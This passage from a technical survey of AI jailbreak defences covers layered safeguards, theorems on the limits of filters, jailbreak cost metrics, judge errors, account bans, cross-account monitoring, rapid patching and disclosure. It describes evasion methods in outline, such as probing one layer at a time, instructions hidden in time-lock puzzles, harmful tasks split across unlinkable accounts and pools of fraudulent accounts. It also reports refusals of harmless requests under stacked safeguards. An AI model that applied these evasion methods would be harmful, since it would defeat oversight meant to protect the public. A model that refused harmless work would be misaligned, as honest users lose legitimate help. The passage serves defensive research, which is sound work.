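Refusals of honest users' requests added up more quickly as safeguards were combined. Of 100 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, 60 were refused under at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had blocked on its own. Some of the safeguards alter the prompt or the instructions, and their combined changes can produce refusals that neither causes alone. The model is old and most of the safeguards were weak, so the percentages won't carry over to a current service, but a provider still has to test the full stack because testing each safeguard separately can miss these extra refusals.

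Layered defenses lose most of their combined benefit when an attacker can test each layer separately. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets past the model's refusals and, independently, one in 1,000 gets past a classifier. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about a million attempts on average. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked each attempt can defeat them one at a time in about 2,000, provided that the two solutions still work together. *STACK* (2025) describes attacks that break a pipeline one component at a time, and Davies and colleagues' search against deployed classifiers also relied on a separate jailbreak for the main model. A provider can make this harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocked the request.

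### Judging the answer alone

Some researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail however well developers train them. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) showed that, under certain assumptions, a filter that reads only answers must allow every answer or none. For any harmful text and any harmless text, a user and a model could share a code that turns the first into the second, and the user could then decode it to recover the harmful text. A filter that has to block everything a user might be able to decode into something harmful therefore has to block every harmless text too.

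The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes. Real models make mistakes, and disguises often make their answers worse. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. This loss of accuracy is weak protection, however, because a model that can run programs can apply a code without errors, as Glukhov and colleagues point out.

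More importantly, the theorem assumes that the filter reads only the answer. The user usually has to explain the code in the prompt, where an exchange classifier can detect it. Glukhov and colleagues say that the theorem does not cover filters that read both the prompt and the answer, or the model's internal states. The theorem also requires the filter to block anything that could be a coded message, whereas a real filter can act on probabilities. A soup recipe could in theory encode instructions for a nerve agent, but a provider that allows soup recipes will rarely be wrong.

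A filter that reads the prompt can still miss some attacks. Glukhov and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine what every possible program will do. A prompt could therefore contain a program whose effect a filter can't determine. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A provider could also wait and judge the program's result, or refuse programs that its filter can't analyse, though refusal would inconvenience honest programmers.

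### A filter weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on input filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the best-known version, the solver has to compute

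$$r^{2^T} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes and $T$ sets the difficulty. Without the primes, the only known approach is to square $r$ repeatedly, $T$ times in a row, and extra processors don't help. Someone who knows the primes can shorten the exponent first and finish in far fewer steps. An attacker can therefore lock an instruction inside a puzzle quickly and hide the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to unlock it, but a much faster filter can't even detect that it is there.

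The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that every model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues built theirs to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions it finds, and they accept that this behaviour is contrived. They also prove versions for stronger filters, but those require the model to share a secret with the attacker or publish a key for encrypting prompts. A model could meet either condition if someone had sabotaged it, but not merely by being vulnerable to jailbreaks.

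The theorem also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internal states. A probe is fast, but it reads activations the model has already computed. If the model has to unlock an instruction before following it, a probe can read the activations afterwards, and output and exchange classifiers can examine the unlocked result. The theorem therefore does not apply to Anthropic's final system, although the system's probe may still miss some attacks.

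A further theorem covers output filters, including ones that run longer than the model. It assumes a malicious model and a kind of harm that no efficient procedure can recognize. Ball and colleagues' example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The assumption about harm fits poorly with clear instructions for making a weapon, since a novice has to be able to read and follow them.

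The gap between a strong model and a weak filter still matters in practice. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) applies the theorem's idea to the lightweight prompt filters that real services use. Similarly, a filter as weak as GPT-3.5 could not have decoded most of the encoded requests that worked on GPT-4.

### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Exchange classifiers and probes protect much less against a user who splits a forbidden task into harmless requests and combines the answers. Glukhov and colleagues also analyse this attack. Blocking the harmless requests would stop honest users from getting answers they need.

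The attacker must know how to divide the task and combine the results. Glukhov and colleagues note that this requirement can make the attack pointless. For example, a model will supply any letter of the alphabet, but someone who knows which letters to request to spell out a harmful text already has the text. The method is most dangerous when the task is easy to plan but its parts are hard to make, as with some software. It helps the attacker less when the difficult step is itself recognizably harmful.

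A monitor with memory can stop a harmful task split across several requests if it can link the requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers an ideal monitor that can't link them, though it has unlimited computation, a complete history of requests and exact information about what each answer provides. If three accounts with no visible connection each request one part of a harmful task, the monitor receives the same information whether they belong to one attacker or to three strangers, so it has to treat both cases the same way.

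The monitor can still stop a fixed attack while refusing few honest requests if the honest users who request the same parts usually return under familiar accounts, because a request from a new account is then suspicious. The monitor loses this signal if honest users also arrive under new accounts, or if the attacker can retry and learn which requests get through.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. They allowed a defence to refuse at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Each of the ten defences either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. An attacker who learned only which requests the monitor allowed or blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed a fixed plan. They chose tasks that a weaker model could split into acceptable requests, so the result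 does not apply to every dangerous project. Where it does apply, a better classifier won't help, and the provider needs information or controls beyond the requests, such as reliable links between accounts or a cost for opening new ones.

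## Measuring resistance in attempts, hours and money

Charging for new accounts deters an attacker only if the whole attack then costs more than the answer is worth, so a provider needs a rough estimate of what attacks cost. Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR) instead. An ASR is hard to interpret on its own, because the same model's ASR can be near 0% or near 100% depending on the attack, the number of attempts, the judge and the attacker's access.

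### What a success rate leaves out

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused every plainly worded harmful request they sent. Three jailbreaks then succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every subject. One needed only an ordinary message. The other two required control of the system prompt, and one of these also required writing the opening of the model's answer, which a chat user cannot do.

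Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, make two of the hidden conditions explicit. For $n$ requests, a judge $J$ and at most $K$ responses per request,

$$\text{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : J \text{ flags at least one of the } K \text{ responses to request } i\,\}$$

Changing $K$, the number of responses an attack can collect per request, can change which attack looks stronger. On the open model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request beat one that wraps it in a fictional story by 32 percentage points, but the rewording attack could collect up to 25 responses per request and the story attack only one. When each could collect at most five, the story attack won by 50 points. The researchers had also reduced the number of separate searches the rewording attack ran, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

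Averaging over attacks hides differences too. In the test suite *aiXamine* (2026), where 100 is perfect resistance, GPT-4o scores 84 against a set of known jailbreaks but 5 against an attacking model that adapts its prompts. Its overall score is 51. An attacker can pick the method that works best, so the 5 is more useful than the overall score.

Reporting the ASR at several values of $N$, as in the prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.6, shows the effect of persistence. But a one-line question and a 70,000-token many-shot prompt each count as one attempt, and the count leaves out any searching the attacker did on a private copy of another model.

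### Counting computation

Cryptographers rate a cipher by its work factor, the computation needed to break it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to jailbreaks. They add up the arithmetic operations that the target, the judge and any attacking model perform, assuming that a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens. They plot the ASR against this total to get a risk-compute curve, and compare models by the computation an attack needs to reach an ASR of 50%.

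Against Qwen2.5-7B, fixed disguises reached 50% success after about 23 trillion operations per request, while a gradient-guided search for a suffix needed 400 trillion. Each step of that search tests 128 candidate suffixes, so counting steps instead of operations would greatly understate the difference in computation between the two attacks.

The curves also show that extra safety training made Qwen3-4B easier to attack with suffixes. The suffix search never reached a 50% ASR against the original model within its ten steps, but reached it against the retrained model after 189 trillion operations. The training barely changed the ASR of fixed disguises after ten attempts, which fell from 86% to 83%, and slightly raised the computation they needed to reach 50%. In the retrained model, the computation needed for an attack also varied about fivefold by subject, and was far higher for harassment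 than for cybercrime.

This method partly measures the target's size. The suffix search needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% against Qwen2.5-7B as against the smallest model in the same family. But the larger model has 15 times as many parameters and so takes about 15 times as much computation per token, so the search itself needed only about a third more work. The absolute totals also call for caution, because by the researchers' own formula, one call to their judge takes about 32 trillion operations, more than several of the totals they report for entire attacks.

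Someone attacking a hosted model doesn't run it, so computation is probably a smaller obstacle than query fees, time and the risk of losing the account. The suffix searches took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, an average of at most three minutes each.

### Counting expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if it produces answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. By December 2025, the institute had found one in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system, because an attack that was already public worked on it. Another system, released six months later, took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

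In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. These gaps help explain why a developer can report strong safeguards at launch while people online quickly post harmful answers from the same model, since the developer's tests and the posts often cover different subjects.

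In a public attack competition, more capable models were not much safer. Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks ($R^2 = 0.097$). The institute attributes the improvement mainly to companies' work on safeguards. This supports the suspicion that the stronger models in Panfilov and colleagues' tests were harder to persuade because of safety work rather than capability itself.

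Results from 2026 are in the same range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), probably describing the same test, reports that it took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

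Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric", and they depend heavily on who is attacking. Anthropic's red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on its final classifier system without finding a universal jailbreak. The institute needed about seven hours to jailbreak a different well-defended system, though a novice would presumably need far longer. Because the systems and the definitions of success differed, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to the defences and how much to the attackers.

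Hours also measure how long an attack takes to discover, and later users may need almost no time to reuse it. The most successful attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took Struppek and colleagues about 15 minutes. The two attacks they developed themselves took 45 and 150 minutes and did no better. A provider can block a published prompt on its own service, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep using that prompt.

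### Putting a price on a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) estimated the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. The team, from FAR.AI, collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources: 23 ways of presenting a harmful request, 21 additions that make refusal less likely, 17 ways of transforming the text and six follow-up messages. These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

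The team used 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried every combination on eight goals per domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 other goals, and those that passed that round were tried on all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

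| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Combinations chosen by an expert were about 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both kinds mostly exploited the same weak points, since they did best in the same domains.

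The $58 and $278 appear to be simple averages, the money spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost an attacker who wants only one jailbreak and stops on finding it. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and tests the promising ones on 95 more, enough to be fairly sure that the jailbreak is reliable. If an attempt costs $c$, a share $s$ of combinations passes the first check and a share $u$ passes both, the expected cost is

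$$c \times (8 + 95s) \times \frac{1}{u} \times d$$

The factor $d$ is at least 1 and is larger when the successful combinations resemble each other. With $c$ at two cents, $s$ at 10%, $u$ at 5% and $d$ at 1.5, the attacker would spend $10.50. The reason for including $d$ is debatable, because an attacker who draws combinations at random needs the same number of draws on average whether or not the successful ones are alike.

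By this estimate, a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 depending on the domain, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581. Both ranges exclude biology, where the random search found nothing on either model. Skipping the cheap first check raises the cost of a chemical weapons jailbreak for Grok 4.5 from $102 to $719, so the cost depends on the attacker's method as well as the model.

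FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the price of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks, while the technical report's estimate for a single jailbreak is $206. The lower figure probably comes from the simple average. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working across every domain tested, but the technical report counts jailbreaks that work in any one domain, and the team found none for Grok 4.5 in biology. The ranking of the four models is much more reliable than the prices, since it stayed the same when the team varied the assumptions behind its estimate.

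### What surviving the test means

The $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound. After 1,000 failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations would succeed. With 100 million possible combinations, up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist. The team gives the same bound for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figure mainly reflects the size of the search. A search ten times as large that also found nothing would support a bound about ten times as high.

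The bound also applies only to an attacker who picks combinations of these techniques at random. Timm and colleagues excluded every attack that learns from the target's responses, because running them for every combination and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

The UK AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but according to The Decoder, the institute couldn't verify the final version. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of June 29, 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. The updates may have worked, or FAR.AI's fixed attacks may have been too weak to find any remaining jailbreak. If an expert charges $200 an hour, six hours cost $1,200, less than a tenth of the lower bound on the cost of a random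 search against the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

Before GPT-5.6's launch, the institute's experts also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further work to turn up similar ones. FAR.AI's result shows that GPT-5.6 Sol resists well-known methods better than some competitors do, but a determined expert might still find a way through. A fixed list of techniques also becomes a weaker test if developers train their models against it.

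### When the judge is wrong

All these measures depend on deciding which responses count as harmful. Nguyen and colleagues used three automated judges to assess the same eight attacks. One attack, translating requests into languages with little training data, ranked first with two judges and last with the third. Its success rate was 96.0% according to a judge that searches for the usual wording of a refusal, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that checks whether the answer is specific and convincing.

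On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 translated-attack responses that the team examined only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker. The classifier wasn't always more lenient than the language model: it gave the fictional-story attack a success rate of zero, while the language model gave it 37.3%. The study had no human labels for individual responses, so it can't establish how often each judge was right.

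Biroli checked his judges by hand in a blind audit of 500 responses. By his own standard of harm, only 14% of the responses flagged by Granite Guardian were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the judge from the HarmBench project. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of all responses, and the HarmBench judge flagged 0.3%. At these rates, Granite Guardian would flag 440 of 10,000 responses, about 62 of them harmful, and the HarmBench judge would flag 30, about 24 of them harmful.

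The stricter judge is therefore more reliable when it flags something, but it misses many harmful responses. Biroli found that 3% of the responses that both judges passed were harmful, with a 95% interval of 1% to 9%. That would be nearly 300 of the same 10,000. Even at 1%, the harmful responses that both judges missed would outnumber those that either one found.

Whether false alarms or misses distort the results more depends on the design of the test. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. If a test makes 100 attempts per request and counts any flagged response as a success, independent false alarms at a rate of 2.3% would produce a recorded success for about 90% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

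FAR.AI's test has the opposite problem. A jailbreak has to succeed on 75% of requests, so false alarms alone are very unlikely to produce a pass, but misses can hide a real jailbreak. If the judge missed 23.6% of harmful answers for every attack, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. In biology, where the judge missed a third, even a perfect jailbreak would average only about 67% and usually fail the test.

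The misses are probably not spread so evenly, since a strong jailbreak should produce clearer, more recognizable answers. The older Grok 4.3 did yield ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, the judge's errors may partly explain why the random search found none in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. They are much less likely to explain the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where the search found none in any domain.

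### Whether a jailbroken answer is any good

A response can comply with a request and still be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when an attacker gets past its refusals. Checking instructions for a bomb is difficult and dangerous, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. If $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $A_J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is

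$$\frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}$$

Many-shot jailbreaking barely affected the models' performance, but attacks in which another language model rewrites the prompt reduced their accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. With a 92% reduction, an attacker would need about 12 times as many answers to get the same number of correct ones, and would also have to recognize which were correct.

Stronger models lose much less, as Zhu and colleagues found with Claude. Of their 28 jailbreaks, 19 put the request and the answer in a cipher, and the weaker models often failed to decode it. Their method favoured the attacker somewhat, because for each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score. A real attacker could do the same, but would have to check which way of asking gives correct answers.

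The two studies used different attacks. The largest losses in the earlier work came from having a language model rewrite the question, which none of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks needs. Such rewriting may still damage answers, but an attacker who wants accurate ones can choose another method. Boundary point jailbreaking, the automated search that defeated deployed classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's scores by only 2%. On the three Claude models that Anthropic protects with classifiers, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers. Some complicated ciphers also evaded the classifiers more than half the time, but they reduced the models' accuracy by about a third.

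Struppek and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that when developers argue that a leading model is safe to release, they shouldn't count on a jailbreak making it less capable.

The tax may remain larger for long tasks. Across the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, jailbreaks reduced scores by 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. Jailbreaks reduced scores by an average of 40% in a preliminary trial where a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training had to act as an agent. Small errors may accumulate over many steps, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

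## Security protocols that limit time and input

A harmful project usually takes many answers, and a provider can close an attacker's account before the attacker has all of them. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $q$. An attempt then has three possible outcomes: success, with probability $p$; a ban, with probability $(1-p)q$; or neither, in which case the attacker tries again. The chance that success comes before a ban is

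$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)q}$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and $q$ at 2%, the attacker's chance of success is about 5% per account, so each success uses up about 21 accounts on average. The average number of attempts per success is $1/p$, or 1,000, the same as without bans. Bans force the attacker to keep getting new accounts, so how much they help depends on how hard accounts are to get.

If a query costs $c$, an account costs $a$, and the project needs $m$ answers that each require a fresh search, the expected cost is

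$$\frac{mc}{p} + a\left(1 + \frac{m(1-p)q}{p}\right)$$

At two cents per query and $10 per account, one answer costs about $230 and fifty cost about $11,000, most of which pays for 1,000 accounts. If replacing each account takes two days, fifty answers take about five and a half years, or 100 days for an attacker who can prepare twenty accounts at a time.

A universal jailbreak would make the attack much cheaper. If the first success gives the attacker a method that then works half the time, the other 49 answers together require about one more account, and the total cost falls from $11,000 to about $240. Anthropic says it designed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 with this difference in mind. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or, if universal, very expensive to produce, and to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly.

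### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but some requests are much harder than others. If half of the requests succeed on 1% of attempts and half on 0.001%, the easy ones take about three accounts each and the hard ones about 2,000. Putting the average $p$ of 0.5% into the formula gives five accounts, far below the true average of about 1,000. For an attacker who would accept any harmful answer, though, the relevant figure is three accounts.

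Attackers can also learn, raising $p$ by using each response to improve the next attempt and lowering $q$ by working out what triggers a ban. A provider can learn from bans too. If one ban exposes other accounts that share a payment card, the attacker may lose twenty at once.

The price of accounts is probably the weakest part of the cost that these protocols impose on attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns to copy Claude's abilities by training other models on its answers. The operators had a different aim from jailbreakers but faced the same bans. In the largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, they used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned the pool, they quickly moved their traffic to a second one. Proxy services create such accounts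 in bulk with false identities and stolen cards, and several organizations can share them. In a separate case, criminals used one company's stolen access key for about three weeks. A stolen key may cost an attacker almost nothing, and blocking it also cuts off its rightful owner.

### Which resource each limit restricts

Providers have several ways to limit attackers, and all of them affect honest users as well.

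| Limit | What it restricts | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | Attempts per account | Interrupts heavy users and automated software |
| Input length | Room for examples and disguises | Rules out long documents |
| Withheld token probabilities and fixed settings | Feedback and control over sampling | Removes a way to measure a model's confidence or vary its output |
| Identity checks | Supply of new accounts | Reduces privacy and excludes people without accepted documents |
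| Bans | Attempts per account | Cuts off people whose work looks suspicious |
| Monitoring across accounts | Attacks spread over many accounts | Requires stored conversations |

An attacker with one account and a limit of 50 requests a day needs 20 days to make 1,000 attempts. More accounts shorten that time. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Daily limits therefore depend on identity checks to keep down the number of accounts. Extra accounts do not get around a length limit, since an attacker still cannot fit 256 examples into a prompt with room for ten.

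Withholding information can be as effective as a strict daily limit. In Kaneko and Baldwin's tests, hiding token probabilities made attacks take about ten times as many queries. If $q$ stays the same, the attacker also faces about ten times as many bans. But providers have to protect what they withhold. Anthropic's interface returns a coded reference in place of Claude's raw reasoning, and Anthropic found that two companies had recovered the reasoning from those references.

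Bans can punish honest users for false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and the provider bans at the first flag, about 39% of honest users who send 1,000 requests will lose their accounts. Waiting for a third flag cuts this to about 1.4%, but it also helps the attacker, who in the first example would need about seven accounts per success instead of 21. Even with the three-flag rule, a chemist whose harmless exchanges the filter flags 2.5% of the time would have about an 88% chance of being banned within 200 requests.

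Providers can reduce such mistakes by looking at the requests a user makes between flags. According to *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), a series of near-duplicates of refused requests is a strong sign that someone is working on a jailbreak. This sign helps distinguish the chemist, who asks many different questions, from an attacker who keeps rewording one. It is less helpful when an honest user rewords a question after a mistaken refusal.

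### Watching many accounts at once

Account-level monitoring combines the evidence about one customer, and batch-level monitoring looks for patterns across all traffic. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2026, describes an automated attack that got past deployed classifiers but triggered many flags in the process. This result supports both kinds of monitoring.

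Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a batch-level monitor for cyberattacks that attackers split among several accounts. A standard monitor scores each conversation for suspicion. The system then converts the conversation into a vector and places it in a cluster with similar ones from other users. When a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious of them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. This step is rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

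The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. Their monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations, and the best standard monitor caught 55% at the same refusal rate. To catch 85%, the new monitor refused 4.30% of harmless conversations and the standard one refused 9.01%. These are clear improvements, but the refusal rates are far too high for a large service. Attacks are also much rarer in real traffic, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew.

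Six testers who could see the monitor's scores and clusters then attacked it for two months under 1,159 user names. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack when they changed accounts. It flagged their requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. This matters for the race because, in the simple formula, the attacker's risk resets with every new account. If shared evidence raises $q$ from 2% to 10%, the attacker needs about 101 accounts per success instead of 21.

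Honest users also act together, which limits how much a provider can infer from similar requests. A class may ask about the same homework, and a company's software may send the same template from several accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, puts a bound on the problem. Suppose that honest groups whose requests look exactly like an attack appear in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks. No test based on the requests alone can then detect the attack with probability above

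$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If such groups appear one week in ten and the provider accepts a false alarm one week in a hundred, it will catch the attack at most 10% of the time.

Khilar tested monitors on real chat logs, looking for campaigns to copy a model. Honest accounts that ran a standard set of test questions triggered the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as real campaigns did. No detector was both sensitive and reliable when the attacker's accounts made up 2.5% of the total or less. Fifty accounts on a service with 100,000 users would be only 0.05%. The monitor did much better when some of the attacker's accounts were already known. Given 30% of them, it found nearly all the others, although the test assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign. Payment and network records can identify those first accounts, so a provider gains most by combining these records with the content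 of requests.

A provider can compare only the conversations it keeps. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable, and says the policy creates real difficulties with customers but lets it investigate jailbreaks. SC Media quotes a warning that organizations in regulated industries need to check whether the policy meets their legal obligations before using the models for sensitive work.

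### The race to fix a jailbreak

Once someone finds a jailbreak, the provider has to fix it before others can do much with it. A fix that takes five days would interrupt a project that needs a month of answers, but would come too late to stop one that needs only an afternoon.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a provider can block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing one example. They tested six attack strategies, including many-shot prompts, ciphers and gradual escalation over several turns. For each, a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the observed example, aimed at other harmful requests. The team then used these imitations and harmless requests to retrain a classifier that reads prompts before the main model does.

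On average across three main models, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of variants it was not trained on, such as a different cipher, by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. The average success rate after retraining was 12% without the imitations and about 1.3% with them. A list of text patterns to block, written by a language model from the same examples, also stopped repeats of an attack but did worse on variants.

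How much this helps depends on how often the jailbreak worked before retraining. If it worked on half of all attempts, with $q$ still at 2%, and retraining makes it 240 times less effective, the attacker needs about 11 accounts per success. If the attacker switches to a variant and retraining makes that only 15 times less effective, one attempt in 30 still works, and the attacker succeeds before being banned 63% of the time. Retraining would probably raise $q$ as well, since a classifier that recognizes an attack can also flag it. But the variants in the test were fixed in advance, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the response works may design around it.

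The method also requires the provider to notice the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that slower checks can identify harmful answers after users have received them. They also point out that a provider has more time if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning, or if attackers try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for something dangerous.

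Later work turned this one-time repair into a routine. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled data, and its accuracy declined over the next nine months as jailbreaks changed. Regular retraining on the detector's own labels let it keep up without new human labels. This worked because the attacks changed slowly. A sudden new type of attack could leave the detector learning from its own mistakes. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) adapted to new waves of attacks in a median of two training updates, though the hardest took 38. The system in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) runs behind a filter in commercial use. It searches live traffic for new jailbreaks and for kinds of harm the filter does not cover, and produces an updated filter when it confirms either.

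### Reporting a jailbreak

Providers learn of many jailbreaks from outside researchers, so how soon they can fix them also depends on whether those researchers can report what they find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that most of these researchers cannot report jailbreaks safely. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report them. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies use bug bounties, which pay for reports. Researchers must be accepted into the programme and sign agreements that bar them from discussing their findings, even after a fix. The agreements also leave it unclear whether researchers may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

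Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, with evidence that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products and says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both find jailbreaks and report them to companies, so they have a stake in the matter, but they quote specific company policies.

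Secrecy is useful because anyone can use a published jailbreak until each affected provider fixes it. Security researchers have traditionally reported a flaw to the company, waited a few months for a fix and then published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to adopt this practice. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn all the affected companies at once and publish how long fixes take. They base the proposal on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

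Companies and researchers also need to agree on which jailbreaks are urgent. Companies currently grade reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and one may treat a finding as critical while another considers it minor. After an alleged jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to Fable 5, Anthropic began work on a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, partly to help developers decide which new findings to address first. It also opened an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which is open to anyone, requires no secrecy agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing.

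### Combining the limits in a safety case

A provider still has to judge whether all these measures together are enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a template for that judgement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. The paper's example concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

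Experts write requests that a harmful project would involve. Red-teamers try to get answers to them, and the developer records how long each person takes. Banning the red-teamers would waste their time, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot use, which matters a great deal if criminals can buy accounts in bulk.

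The result is an estimate of $E(r)$, the time it takes to get around the safeguards for $r$ requests. If a novice with an unguarded model makes $Q$ requests a day, the safeguards delay the same progress from day $r/Q$ to day $r/Q + E(r)$:

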